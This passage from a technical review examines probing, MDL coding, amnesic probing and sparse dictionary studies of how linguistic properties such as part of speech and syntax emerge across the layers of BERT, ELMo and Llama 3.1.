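They concluded that researchers measuring information should use the strongest probe available. For each estimate on multilingual BERT, they trained 50 deep networks and kept the best one. They compared the results with those for fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was initially 3.61 bits, falling to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 given BERT's. BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages tested. For dependency labels it did better in all eleven, by at most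 12% of the initial uncertainty.

In theory BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's, so results that suggest they do must come from probes trained on too little data. Even these powerful probes partly measured how easy the labels were to learn.

The usual reply is that ease of extraction is what probing should measure in the first place. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim but point out that nobody had defined it properly. Hewitt and colleagues compare the situation to encryption. An encrypted document and the original carry the same information about the document's topic, but only one is much use to a reader without the key. They use a measure called $\mathcal{V}$-information, which limits the reader to a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is that of the best probe in the family:

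$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right]$$

Unlike mutual information, this kind of usable information can increase from layer to layer, because a layer can put a property into a form that the probes can decode. The pipeline-order claim is therefore meaningful again, but only relative to a type of probe. It describes at which layers the labels become accessible to a small two-layer network, and another type of probe could give a different order.

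### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to put a number on ease of extraction. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

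$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{M} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $M$ is the number of blocks. The term $q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label $y_j$ when it sees the activation $x_j$. If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, the code is short. A probe that needs most of the data to reach the same final accuracy produces a long one. This is the online code. An alternative, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

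| Part of speech in ELMo | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Online code: real tags (thousand bits) | Online code: random tags (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 against 97.31) and lower accuracy with another (97.38 against 97.48), while the code lengths of the two layers remained clearly different. The expected layer in the BERT study is calculated from differences between successive scores, so noise of this size could affect the contribution of individual layers.

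For parts of speech, layer 1 does better on code length and layer 2 does better on selectivity, but the two results are compatible. Tags may be easier to learn from layer 1 partly because words are easier to recognise there, an advantage that is penalised under selectivity but not under code length.

Voita and Titov also applied their method to seven of the eight edge-probing tasks, again on ELMo. Entities and relations did slightly better at layer 2 when measured by accuracy, and the other five tasks did better at layer 1. All seven did better at layer 1 when measured by variational code, but layer 2 was marginally ahead for entities and relations when measured by online code. A pipeline is hard to detect in a model with only two layers, but the small differences that suggested one depended on the measure.

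They repeated the tests on an ELMo with random weights above layer 0. For parts of speech, the trained layer 1 shortened the variational code from 483,000 bits to 209,000. The random layer 1 shortened it to 273,000, about 77% of the trained layer's saving. For dependencies, the share was 71%. The online code gives similar shares, 62% for parts of speech and 68% for dependencies. For semantic roles, the shares from the two codes are too far apart to be useful (57% and 9%). Much of the early gain on parts of speech and dependencies therefore seems to come from mixing in nearby words, which even an untrained network does. This fits the suspicion of Tenney and colleagues that shallow statistics explain many of BERT's early gains.

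### Setting the word itself aside

Suppose a layer held only the part-of-speech information that the word itself doesn't give away. A probe on that layer would do worse than a probe on layer 0, because few words are ambiguous, and the layer would look uninformative. Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing to avoid this. They train one probe on a word's layer 0 vector $B$ joined to its vector $h_\ell$ at the layer of interest, and another on $B$ joined to a string of zeros. The layer's contribution is the difference:

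$$\text{Perf}([B; h_\ell]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

In ELMo, conditional probing halved the gap between layers 1 and 2 for parts of speech. The ordinary comparison with layer 0 gave 0.20 bits at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, the ordinary comparison showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available at layer 0 faded, while the information that came from context remained accessible much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditional probing made no difference.

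The conditional probing result weakens the evidence from single-layer curves more than the evidence from the expected layer, because the BERT study's cumulative probes always had access to layer 0. This gave them a similar safeguard, though an imperfect one, since they added the layers' vectors instead of concatenating them. The result is compatible with parts of speech becoming accessible early, but it counts against the further idea that the model has finished processing them by the late layers.

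*Beyond Decodability* reverses probing by predicting the activations of 12-layer BERT from a list of known features. Removing the syntactic features made the prediction worse even with context-free word vectors still on the list, so BERT's syntactic information is more than a by-product of word identity. Removing the word vectors made the prediction worse still, but such comparisons depend on how many numbers represent each kind of feature.

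### Removing information layer by layer

None of these corrections shows whether BERT uses what the probes find. Elazar and colleagues tested this with amnesic probing, which erases a property and measures how much worse the model then predicts words. They also applied the method to each layer of the 12-layer BERT in turn. They erased the property from one layer's activations, ran the remaining layers, and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions.

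With the words visible, as in the pipeline study, erasing coarse part-of-speech tags did the most damage at layer 11, lowering accuracy by 41 percentage points. Erasing named entities also did the most damage at layer 11, lowering accuracy by 31 points. The late peak for entities roughly fits the pipeline, but the late peak for parts of speech contradicts it if "layer" means where the model uses the information. When the word to be predicted was masked, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between the two settings, because the number of deleted directions differs.

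Another possible explanation for the peak at layer 11 is that an early erasure leaves more layers to rebuild the lost information. When the words were visible, later layers rebuilt most of the part-of-speech information erased at one of the first seven layers, and probes on those later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. After an erasure in the second half of the network, they scored 17 to 46 points below. Early erasures may therefore have little effect even if BERT normally relies on the information at those layers.

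The erasing method is also cruder than it first seemed, since erasing fine-grained part-of-speech tags deleted 585 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions in this version of BERT. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on visible words at the end of the network and compared the original method with two that delete only one direction per label. Mean projection finds each direction by comparing the average vector of one class with that of all the others. LEACE has been proven to remove everything a linear probe could use. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was 94.1%.

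| Accuracy after deleting | Original method | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With the original method, random deletions did more harm than deleting dependency labels or fine tags, so those drops are not evidence that BERT uses either property. The newer methods pass this random-deletion control for all three properties. Their results confirm that BERT relies on parts of speech, but the drop from deleting the coarse tags is only 4 to 7 points, compared with 32 in the original study. The layer-by-layer results still depend on the original method, so the exact location of the peaks is doubtful.

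### How strong is the order?

Niu and colleagues tested how well the published results fit a pipeline. They took the ten sentence-level tasks of Jawahar and colleagues, grouped from lowest to highest as surface, syntactic and semantic, and found the layer at which each task scored best. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which compares tasks two at a time and reaches 1 if the task from the higher group always has the later layer. Over all ten tasks, τ was 0.596. Without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, it fell to 0.269, so most of the apparent order came from those two tasks peaking early. When each task had to have a layer of its own, τ was 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them.

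The result depends heavily on which tasks count as semantic. The semantic group includes tense, subject number and object number, which Niu and colleagues agree are arguably syntactic. If these three tasks are moved to the syntactic group, the same best layers give a τ of 0.60 without any surface tasks. Only two semantic tasks then remain, spotting a replaced word and spotting swapped clauses, and two tasks chosen at random from the eight non-surface tasks would do as well about one time in nine. Ten tasks are too few to show whether syntax comes before meaning.

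Niu and colleagues also calculated the two correlations mentioned earlier for the layer study by Tenney and colleagues: 0.933 for the expected layer (p = 0.0005) and 0.319 for the centre of gravity (p = 0.44). Their ordering puts proto-roles and relations, which have no traditional place in the pipeline, in the last two of its eight positions. The information for these two tasks is also spread most evenly over the network, which probably explains much of the gap between the correlations.

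A task spread evenly across the layers scores near layer 12 on both measures. This is late by expected layer, because most gains on the other tasks come by layer 7, but early or average by centre of gravity, because the other tasks' mixing weights are mostly in layers 9 to 20. The two tasks therefore strengthen one correlation and weaken the other, even though neither peaks in a late layer.

A task can have a later expected layer because its gains are more spread out, even if they don't peak any later. In a made-up example, 80% of the improvement on one task comes at layer 1 and the rest is spread evenly over all 24 layers, so its expected layer is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 12.5 = 3.3$. For another task, the shares are 20% and 80%, which gives $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 12.5 = 10.2$. The second task's expected layer is about seven layers later, but both tasks improve most at layer 1. The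 real data look somewhat similar. Niu and colleagues report that the largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. The evenness of the gains followed the pipeline order almost as closely as the expected layer did, with an absolute correlation of 0.869.

They also call it a fallacy to average layer numbers, because the numbers are ranks, and the step from layer 1 to layer 2 need not involve as much processing as the step from 20 to 21. This objection seems less serious. Someone who asks how many layers a probe needs before it gets a typical example right can reasonably average them, but the average can't show how much processing those layers did or whether the task is done in particular layers. De Vries and colleagues saw peaks and valleys in the mixing weights of their Dutch and multilingual models, and a single average can't describe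 those either.

As an alternative, Niu and colleagues ranked each task's gains by size and measured how closely that ranking followed the order of the layers. A high value means the gains shrink steadily with depth, so deep tasks should have low values.

| Task | τ between size of gain and depth |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Named entities | 0.377 |
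| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

Parts of speech are still the shallowest task, but coreference, the last stage of the pipeline, now looks slightly shallower than constituents. The correlation with the pipeline order is −0.793 (p = 0.02) across all eight tasks. For the six traditional stages alone, the same coefficients give a correlation of −0.70, which is not statistically significant with so few tasks. The ranks are also rough, because they had to be read from the bars of an unlabelled chart.

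Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit another explanation equally well, in which all the layers carry surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel, and the semantic information is spread more evenly. This agrees with the 2019 study's findings on semantic tasks. It is also compatible with the modest version of the order, because a task that improves over more layers needs more of them on average.

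### GridLoc

The same paper introduces a new probe, GridLoc, which can choose among a sentence's tokens as well as among BERT's layers. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the activations $H^{(\ell)}$ of all the tokens and gives each one a weight. The weighted sum is a single vector for that layer, $\hat{H}^{(\ell)}$. GridLoc then weights the layers in the same way, and a classifier predicts the label from the result:

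$$A^{\text{token},(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(w^{\text{token}} \cdot \text{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\right), \qquad A^{\text{layer}} = \text{softmax}\left(w^{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat{H}\right)$$

GridLoc's mixing weights can vary from sentence to sentence, unlike those in the BERT layer study, which were the same for every sentence. GridLoc also avoids a weakness of the study by Jawahar and colleagues, which examined only the special token at the start of the input.

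Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the same ten sentence-level tasks, using 20 random seeds per task and 30 passes through the training data (epochs) per seed. They recorded the most heavily weighted layer after every epoch, which gave 600 values per task. τ was 0.503 over all the tasks but fell to 0.134 without the surface tasks. The 600 values reduce the noise for each task, but they come from only 20 training runs per task and add no new tasks, so the doubts about the grouping apply here too.

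The preferred layer was unstable. For tense, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.4 layers. For detecting disturbed word order, the standard deviation was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another, and the first seed also produced a spike at layer 12 that the second did not. Many probing papers report a single training run, which could give a misleading location.

The preferred tokens were much more stable. For nearly every task, GridLoc put most of its weight on the same token at every layer, and usually on one that made linguistic sense. This was the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for subject number, and the conjunction for swapped clauses.

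The exception was the task of predicting the depth of a sentence's parse tree, where GridLoc weighted different kinds of words at different layers. Prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT distinguishes parts of speech, since the labels for tree depth don't include them. They also argue that it contradicts the pipeline, because words from a single stage, part-of-speech tagging, are spread over several layers. But the weights show where a word was useful for estimating tree depth, which need not be where BERT determined its part of speech. Niu and colleagues themselves call the connection between the two unclear.

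GridLoc has two larger limitations as a test of the 2019 claim. Its tasks concern whole sentences, so it never tests entities, semantic roles or coreference, and it covers parts of speech only indirectly. It also treats attention weights as evidence of where information is. Niu and colleagues argue that attention can't overfit because training doesn't optimise it, but training adjusts the attention weights to reduce the same prediction error as the rest of the probe. In effect, GridLoc is a more flexible version of the mixing weights, which were weak evidence for the pipeline from the start, and it does not retest the cumulative scores that had supported the pipeline well.

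Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, found some evidence for a rough order without using a classifier for linguistic labels. The study fitted a Gaussian distribution to the activations of ordinary text at each layer, then measured how improbable the activations of other sentences were under that distribution. It tested 12 sets of sentence pairs, each pair made up of a normal sentence and an anomalous version. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors generally began to stand out at earlier layers than errors of meaning, and violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer. These results broadly support the view that grammar comes before meaning, but the categories are too coarse to test the order of the stages in between.

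## A sparse dictionary learned on BERT itself

Almost all the tests so far began with a list of linguistic properties to look for. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead learned a sparse dictionary from the activations of the 12-layer BERT, without labels, and then looked at what its features responded to. They hoped to avoid three weaknesses of probing: most probing tasks are too simple to show what a model can do, a probe can only confirm structure that someone already had in mind, and it is hard to tell where in the network a representation arises. Their paper is probably the closest thing to a direct comparison with the 2019 studies, because it uses the same model.

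### Non-negative sparse coding

The idea came from older word vectors, which ignore context. Researchers had found that they could break such vectors into a few meaningful parts. In one example, "apple" was 0.16 parts "fruit", 0.22 parts "mobile and IT" and 0.09 parts "dessert", with the rest under other headings. Yun and colleagues supposed that BERT's activation for a word in context breaks up in the same way. They called the parts transformer factors, which are dictionary features under another name. Each activation $x$ is approximately a sum of feature directions $\Phi_c$ with strengths $\alpha_c$ that can't be negative:

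$$x \approx \sum_{c=1}^{m} \alpha_c\, \Phi_c, \qquad \alpha_c \ge 0$$

Given a dictionary, the strengths for an activation are the ones that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\left\|x - \sum_{c=1}^{m} \alpha_c\, \Phi_c\right\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{m} \alpha_c$$

As in an SAE's loss, one term penalises rebuilding error and the other penalises active features. Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the directions fixed and solves for the strengths of a batch of 200 activations. The second holds those strengths fixed and adjusts the directions slightly to reduce the error, keeping each direction's length at 1 or less. Very frequent words such as "the" get less weight in the second step so that they do not dominate the dictionary. Yun and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27. Training took 200,000 steps, or about two days on one graphics card.

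The main difference from an SAE is that there is no encoder. An SAE computes all the strengths in a single pass, while sparse coding solves a small optimisation problem for every activation. For a direction of length 1, the solution satisfies

$$\alpha_c = \max\left(0,\; \Phi_c \cdot \Big(x - \sum_{j \neq c} \alpha_j\, \Phi_j\Big) - \lambda\right)$$

A feature's strength is therefore the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained, measured along the feature's direction, minus $\lambda$. If that part measures 5, the strength is 4.73, and if it measures 0.2, the feature is off because 0.2 is less than $\lambda$. Since a feature's strength depends on which other features are active, it is not a linear function of the activation, unlike the score of a linear probe.

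### One dictionary for twelve layers

Yun and colleagues pooled the activations of all 12 layers and learned a single dictionary from them. Because of the residual stream, they expected a direction to mean the same thing at layer 3 as at layer 9. A shared dictionary also avoids having to match features between layers, since feature 30 is the same direction in every layer. Other researchers later took this approach with newer models.

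To see where a feature belongs, they calculated an importance score for it at each layer. This is the average of its 1,000 largest strengths there:

$$I_c^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{x \,\in\, X_c^{(\ell)}} \alpha_c(x)$$

where $X_c^{(\ell)}$ is the set of 1,000 activations at layer $\ell$ on which feature $c$ is strongest. The layer with the highest score dates the feature. Some features peak in the early layers and then slowly weaken, and others build up gradually and peak after layer 6. When Yun and colleagues did the same calculation for individual numbers in BERT's activations, the curves had no clear pattern.

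The curves for the features are fairly smooth, so early features persist to the last layer, but with less and less weight as others join them. Layer normalisation may cause part of this decline, because BERT rescales each vector after every addition, which tends to shrink the contributions of earlier layers.

A peak shows where a feature is strongest, which may not be where the information first appears in BERT, so the importance score is more like the centre of gravity in the layer study by Tenney and colleagues than that study's expected layer. If the direction representing a property changed between layers 4 and 8, the shared dictionary would show one feature fading and another emerging, even though the property was present throughout.

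### The verb "left"

The best-documented feature is number 30, which responds to the word "left". At layer 0, its strongest examples include a man who left his family, a left hand and the left wing of a party. At layer 2 most of them are about leaving, and by layer 4, according to Yun and colleagues, all of them are.

They checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of English text in which annotators marked the part of speech of every word. At layer 0, the feature was on average no stronger for "left" as a verb than for its other uses, as expected, since BERT has not yet added any context there. It was stronger for the verb at layer 2 and more so at layer 4, where its values for the two groups barely overlapped.

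Yun and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that had to decide whether "left" was a verb from a single number, the strength of feature 30 at layer 4. They compared it with two part-of-speech taggers:

| Is "left" a verb here? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Feature 30 at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

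One feature from a dictionary learned without labels can match a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech, which is impressive. But the taggers have to handle every word and every tag, whereas the logistic regression makes one distinction for one word. The regression is in effect a probe with a single input, and it still needs labels to set the threshold that separates the word's uses as a verb from its other uses. Yun and colleagues describe no separate test sentences, though a classifier with so few parameters is unlikely to overfit much. The greater weakness is that they report this test for only one word.

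The test also supports a slightly different description of feature 30 from the paper's "leaving, exiting". The paper's 15 examples for layer 4 include a man who left everything to his son, a story left unfinished and a government that left thousands unemployed. In all three, "left" is a verb form, but nobody departs. The feature seems to mark a part of speech more than a word sense. This makes it more relevant to the pipeline, because it shows that an ambiguous word's part of speech becomes clear within the first third of the network.

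Some other early features also fit their names loosely. Feature 33 is named for the noun "light", but its top examples include a light-brown car and a light-industrial building. Feature 47, for vegetation, responds to trees and plants in general, so it groups words by topic rather than picking out one meaning of an ambiguous word.

### Patterns that form in the middle layers

Most features that peak after layer 6 respond to phrases or longer stretches of text. For ten of them, Yun and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the highest strengths at each of four layers and worked out what percentage fitted the pattern:

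| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion in brackets | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| Consecutive years naming a sports season | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| List of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Person introduced by name and career | 15.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| US place written as city, state | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |
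| Doing something again or renewing it | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Something unfortunate happening | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Time span in years | 97.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| African names | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The unit-conversion feature develops in stages. At layer 10, nearly all the tokens that activate it most strongly are in phrases that give a measurement and then repeat it in another unit, such as inches and centimetres. At layers 4 and 6, none are, but the examples already contain brackets around footballers' goal tallies, journal issue numbers, or actors' names after their roles. Yun and colleagues infer that BERT builds the pattern gradually from simpler pieces.

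These percentages measure what share of a feature's strongest responses are to unit conversions, not what share of all unit conversions the feature responds to. Layer 6 could still have information about unit conversions along other directions, even though its percentage is zero.

Purity and strength also place features at different layers. Yun and colleagues class all ten features as mid-level, but eight of them are more than 90% pure by layer 6, and three already are at layer 4. A feature can evidently be recognisable some layers before it is strongest. The layer study has a similar gap between its differential scores and its mixing weights.

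For feature 35, which they named "consecutive adjective", Yun and colleagues went further and edited the text. They started from a review that praised an album with a string of adjectives and measured the feature's strength at layer 8:

| Change to the sentence | Strength |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
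| Neutral adjectives | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by an unknown-word symbol | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

They concluded that the feature responds more strongly the closer a text comes to the pattern. But it responds more weakly to a long list of neutral adjectives than to a sentence with three of its consecutive adjectives removed, even though the list is a better example of the pattern. The feature appears to depend on the evaluative language of reviews at least as much as on grammar. Without these edits, the feature's name would have looked fine, because readers notice the strings of adjectives in the examples first.

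Feature 99 has a similar problem. Its name is "past tense", but in all 15 printed examples a critic, magazine, publisher or similar body ranks, describes or releases something. A general past-tense feature should also respond to verbs like "walked" and "sank".

### Repetition and the openings of biographies

The patterns Yun and colleagues call high-level span longer passages. To find which words affected a feature's strength, they used LIME, a method for explaining the output of any model. LIME hides random words in the passage, records how the feature's strength changes, and fits a linear model that gives each word a weight. A large positive weight means that the word's presence strengthens the feature.

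Feature 297 responds at layer 10 to text that repeats itself. One example mentions the same song title twice, and another repeats a phrase about airline passengers three times. Since the repeated words differ from passage to passage, Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects near-identical vectors regardless of their content. Feature 322 responds to the beginnings of biographies. The words with high weights include names, dates of birth, family relations and careers.

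They interpret the biography feature as a combination of mid-level features. This is plausible, but LIME only links the biography feature to words in the input. To show that the feature for a name and career contributes to it, they would have had to switch off the name-and-career feature and check whether the biography feature weakened.

### How well the features fit the pipeline

The dictionary results broadly agree with the pipeline-order claim. The verb "left" is distinct from the word's other senses by layer 4, patterns within a phrase mostly become clear between layers 4 and 8, and the examples of features that depend on a whole passage come from layer 10. Jawahar and colleagues described a similar progression in a BERT model of the same size.

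The agreement is partly built into the method, however. Yun and colleagues use the position of a feature's peak to decide whether it is low-level, so low-level features could hardly peak late. They found that features with early peaks usually concern single words. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) states the result more strongly, crediting the 2021 paper with revealing that shallow layers capture low-level features and deeper layers capture high-level patterns.

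The individual stages of the pipeline are much harder to find among the features. The features for noun lists and relative clauses belong to syntax, and those for names of people and places are related to named entities, but no stage covers unit conversions, sports seasons or misfortunes. None of the features in the paper's main text corresponds to semantic roles or coreference. The repetition feature comes closest to coreference, but it responds to the same words appearing twice, whereas coreference also links different words that refer to the same thing.

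Among the features that have a linguistic counterpart, syntax does not consistently come before meaning. At layer 4, the misfortune feature is 94% pure, while the noun-list feature is 8% pure. A possessive "'s" feature is among the mid-level ones, even though recognising a possessive usually takes very little context. The number of elements a pattern requires may better predict the layer at which its feature emerges. "Died" or "suffered" is often enough to indicate misfortune, while a unit conversion needs two numbers, two units and a pair of brackets. This is only a guess, since it is based on ten hand-picked patterns.

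The persistence of early features is consistent with the pipeline-order claim, but it counts against the idea that each layer holds one stage and passes only the result to the next layer. It is also consistent with what Hewitt and colleagues found for parts of speech in RoBERTa.

It is hard to say how far these findings generalise, because Yun and colleagues found and named the features by looking at their strongest examples. They separated mid-level from high-level features by eye, because the two types have similar importance curves. They don't report how many features of each type peak at each layer, so we can't tell whether the published examples are typical. The choice of text probably matters too, since the examples look like Wikipedia articles, in which bracketed unit conversions and formulaic biographies are unusually common. They also report no test of whether removing a feature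 changes BERT's predictions.

### Later dictionaries for BERT and its relatives

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, later applied sparse coding to every layer of four small versions of BERT. They objected that an easily described feature is weak evidence that activations are sums of a few directions, so they developed a measure of sparsity and tested it on artificial data. By this measure, all the layers were sparse, with layer 0 the sparsest, the middle layers less sparse, and the last layers sparser again. This fits the idea that more features become active as depth increases, at least until the model has to predict a word. Deng and colleagues did not identify the features in BERT's later layers, so their results are not evidence about the order of linguistic stages.

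*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) trained SAEs on the 12-layer BERT before and after fine-tuning it to classify film reviews, app reviews and news headlines. The SAEs had 1,024 features each and covered layers 3, 6 and 12. In each SAE, Nadipalli examined the three features whose strength varied most. Before fine-tuning on film reviews, the three at layer 3 responded mainly to general words such as prepositions and articles. Afterwards, the three at that layer responded to words such as "cast", "plot" and "director". At layer 12, fine-tuning produced a sharp contrast between positive and negative reviews that had hardly been visible before.

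Nadipalli concludes that early layers stay general while late layers specialise. Average activations support this, since they are nearly identical in the two versions of BERT in the early layers and clearly different after layer 10. The SAE features support it less well, because those at layer 3 also changed considerably. Three features out of 1,024 are also a very small sample, and the most variable features before fine-tuning need not correspond to the most variable ones after it. The study would also be circular as evidence for the pipeline, because Nadipalli cites BERT's pipeline-like behaviour as a reason for choosing those three layers.

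Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, came closer to testing whether learned features are used. Their method assigns each token to one learned concept, whereas an SAE represents it as a sum of several features. They compared the two on fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa by removing the concept behind the most influential word from the vector for the whole text and measuring how much worse a probe then classified it. For film reviews in BERT, accuracy fell by 35.6% with their method and 43.5% with an SAE that linked layers 8 and 12. The comparison is uneven because they removed several directions for the SAE and only one for their own method. They also worked mainly with that pair of layers and with topics, toxicity and sentiment, none of which is a pipeline stage.

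A dictionary can also match linguistic categories because it was trained to. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) describes one with 64 features for a small sentence encoder related to BERT. Many of its features specialise in particular parts of speech, but its training objective rewarded predicting parts of speech and dependencies, so it isn't independent evidence for the probing results.

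A literature search in December 2026 found no SAE study of every layer of BERT, or of a successor such as ModernBERT. The nearest equivalent, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), covers all 18 layers of Geneformer, a BERT-type model that processes gene data instead of text. Of the 82,525 active features in its dictionaries, 52.4% have a statistically significant match in at least one of five biological databases. Matching BERT's features against annotated text in a similar way, layer by layer, would show how common features for each pipeline stage are and in which layers they are most common.

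## A survey of 145 linguistic phenomena across the layers of Llama 3.1

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for dictionary features matching 145 linguistic phenomena at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer next-word model from Meta. They divided the network into four stages, from word forms at the bottom to figurative language at the top. This appears to be the broadest dictionary study of linguistic depth. Its evidence is fairly good for individual features but much weaker for the four stages.

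### The phenomena and the dictionaries

The list has 99 English phenomena and 46 Chinese ones. It includes prefixes, plural nouns, relative clauses, tag questions, hyperbole and polite requests. Jing and colleagues assign each phenomenon to one or more of four domains: morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, and pragmatics (how context and the speaker's intentions shape meaning). An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (2025), covered only 18 phenomena but had two additional domains, both about speech sounds.

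Each phenomenon has 50 pairs of sentences, one containing the phenomenon and the other minimally edited to remove it. For "be" as a linking verb, "Summer is the best season" becomes "Summer ranks as the best season". The researchers wrote five pairs by hand, used a language model to expand them to 50, and then corrected the results. Since the topic and most of the words stay the same, a feature that fires on only one sentence in a pair probably isn't responding to the topic. Yun and colleagues named BERT's features from the passages that activated them most, without this control.

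The edit still changes some words, though, and a feature may respond to those words instead of the phenomenon. In the "Summer" example, a feature for the word "is" would do perfectly well. One of the pragmatic phenomena is "given" information, which the listener already knows about. In one of its pairs, the edit just deletes "the" from "Have you seen the blue notebook anywhere?" A feature for "the" would pass that test at the very bottom of the network. (The edited sentence is also ungrammatical, which the guidelines for the dataset forbid.)

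The dictionaries are *OpenSAE*, a set of SAEs that THU-KEG, a research group at Tsinghua University, trained on Llama's residual stream. Each has 262,144 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in an activation. These SAEs limit the number of active features directly, by keeping the 128 strongest on each token and setting the others to zero. Because they take the residual stream as input, their features may reflect computation in earlier layers.

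Jing and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 31. Their layer 0 is the first transformer layer, which already mixes in context, whereas layer 0 in the BERT studies is the context-free embedding.

### Scoring a feature

For every dictionary feature, Jing and colleagues calculated two proportions. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of sentences with the phenomenon on which the feature fires. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of sentences without it on which the feature stays silent. Their harmonic mean is the feature representation confidence (FRC):

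$$\text{FRC} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{PS} \cdot \text{PN}}{\text{PS} + \text{PN}}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either proportion is low. The invented counts below are for three features that might represent the passive:

| Invented counts | Fires on passive sentences | Silent on edited sentences | PS | PN | FRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Feature B | 50 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
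| Feature C | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

For feature A, the calculation is $2 \cdot 0.90 \cdot 0.80 / 1.70 = 0.85$. Feature B scores badly because it fires on almost everything, even though it never misses a passive. Feature C has the best score, but it may respond only to the word "by", which 40 of the passives contain. The score does not show whether a feature responds to a word like this or represents the construction itself.

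The proportions called "necessity" and "sufficiency" only describe when a feature fires, so neither shows that Llama uses the feature. The terms come from the study of causation. In medical testing, the same proportions would be called specificity and sensitivity.

At each layer, Jing and colleagues kept the ten features with the highest FRC and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judge from each feature's activations whether it matched the phenomenon. The prompt named the phenomenon, which may have encouraged GPT-4o to find it. Three linguists then reviewed 290 of the candidates and agreed with GPT-4o on 279. On the other 11, the linguists were stricter, rejecting ten features that GPT-4o had accepted and accepting one that it had rejected, although Jing and colleagues concluded that the linguists were more lenient. The linguists accepted 121 of the 290, so they often judged that a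 feature among the highest-scoring at its layer did not match the phenomenon.

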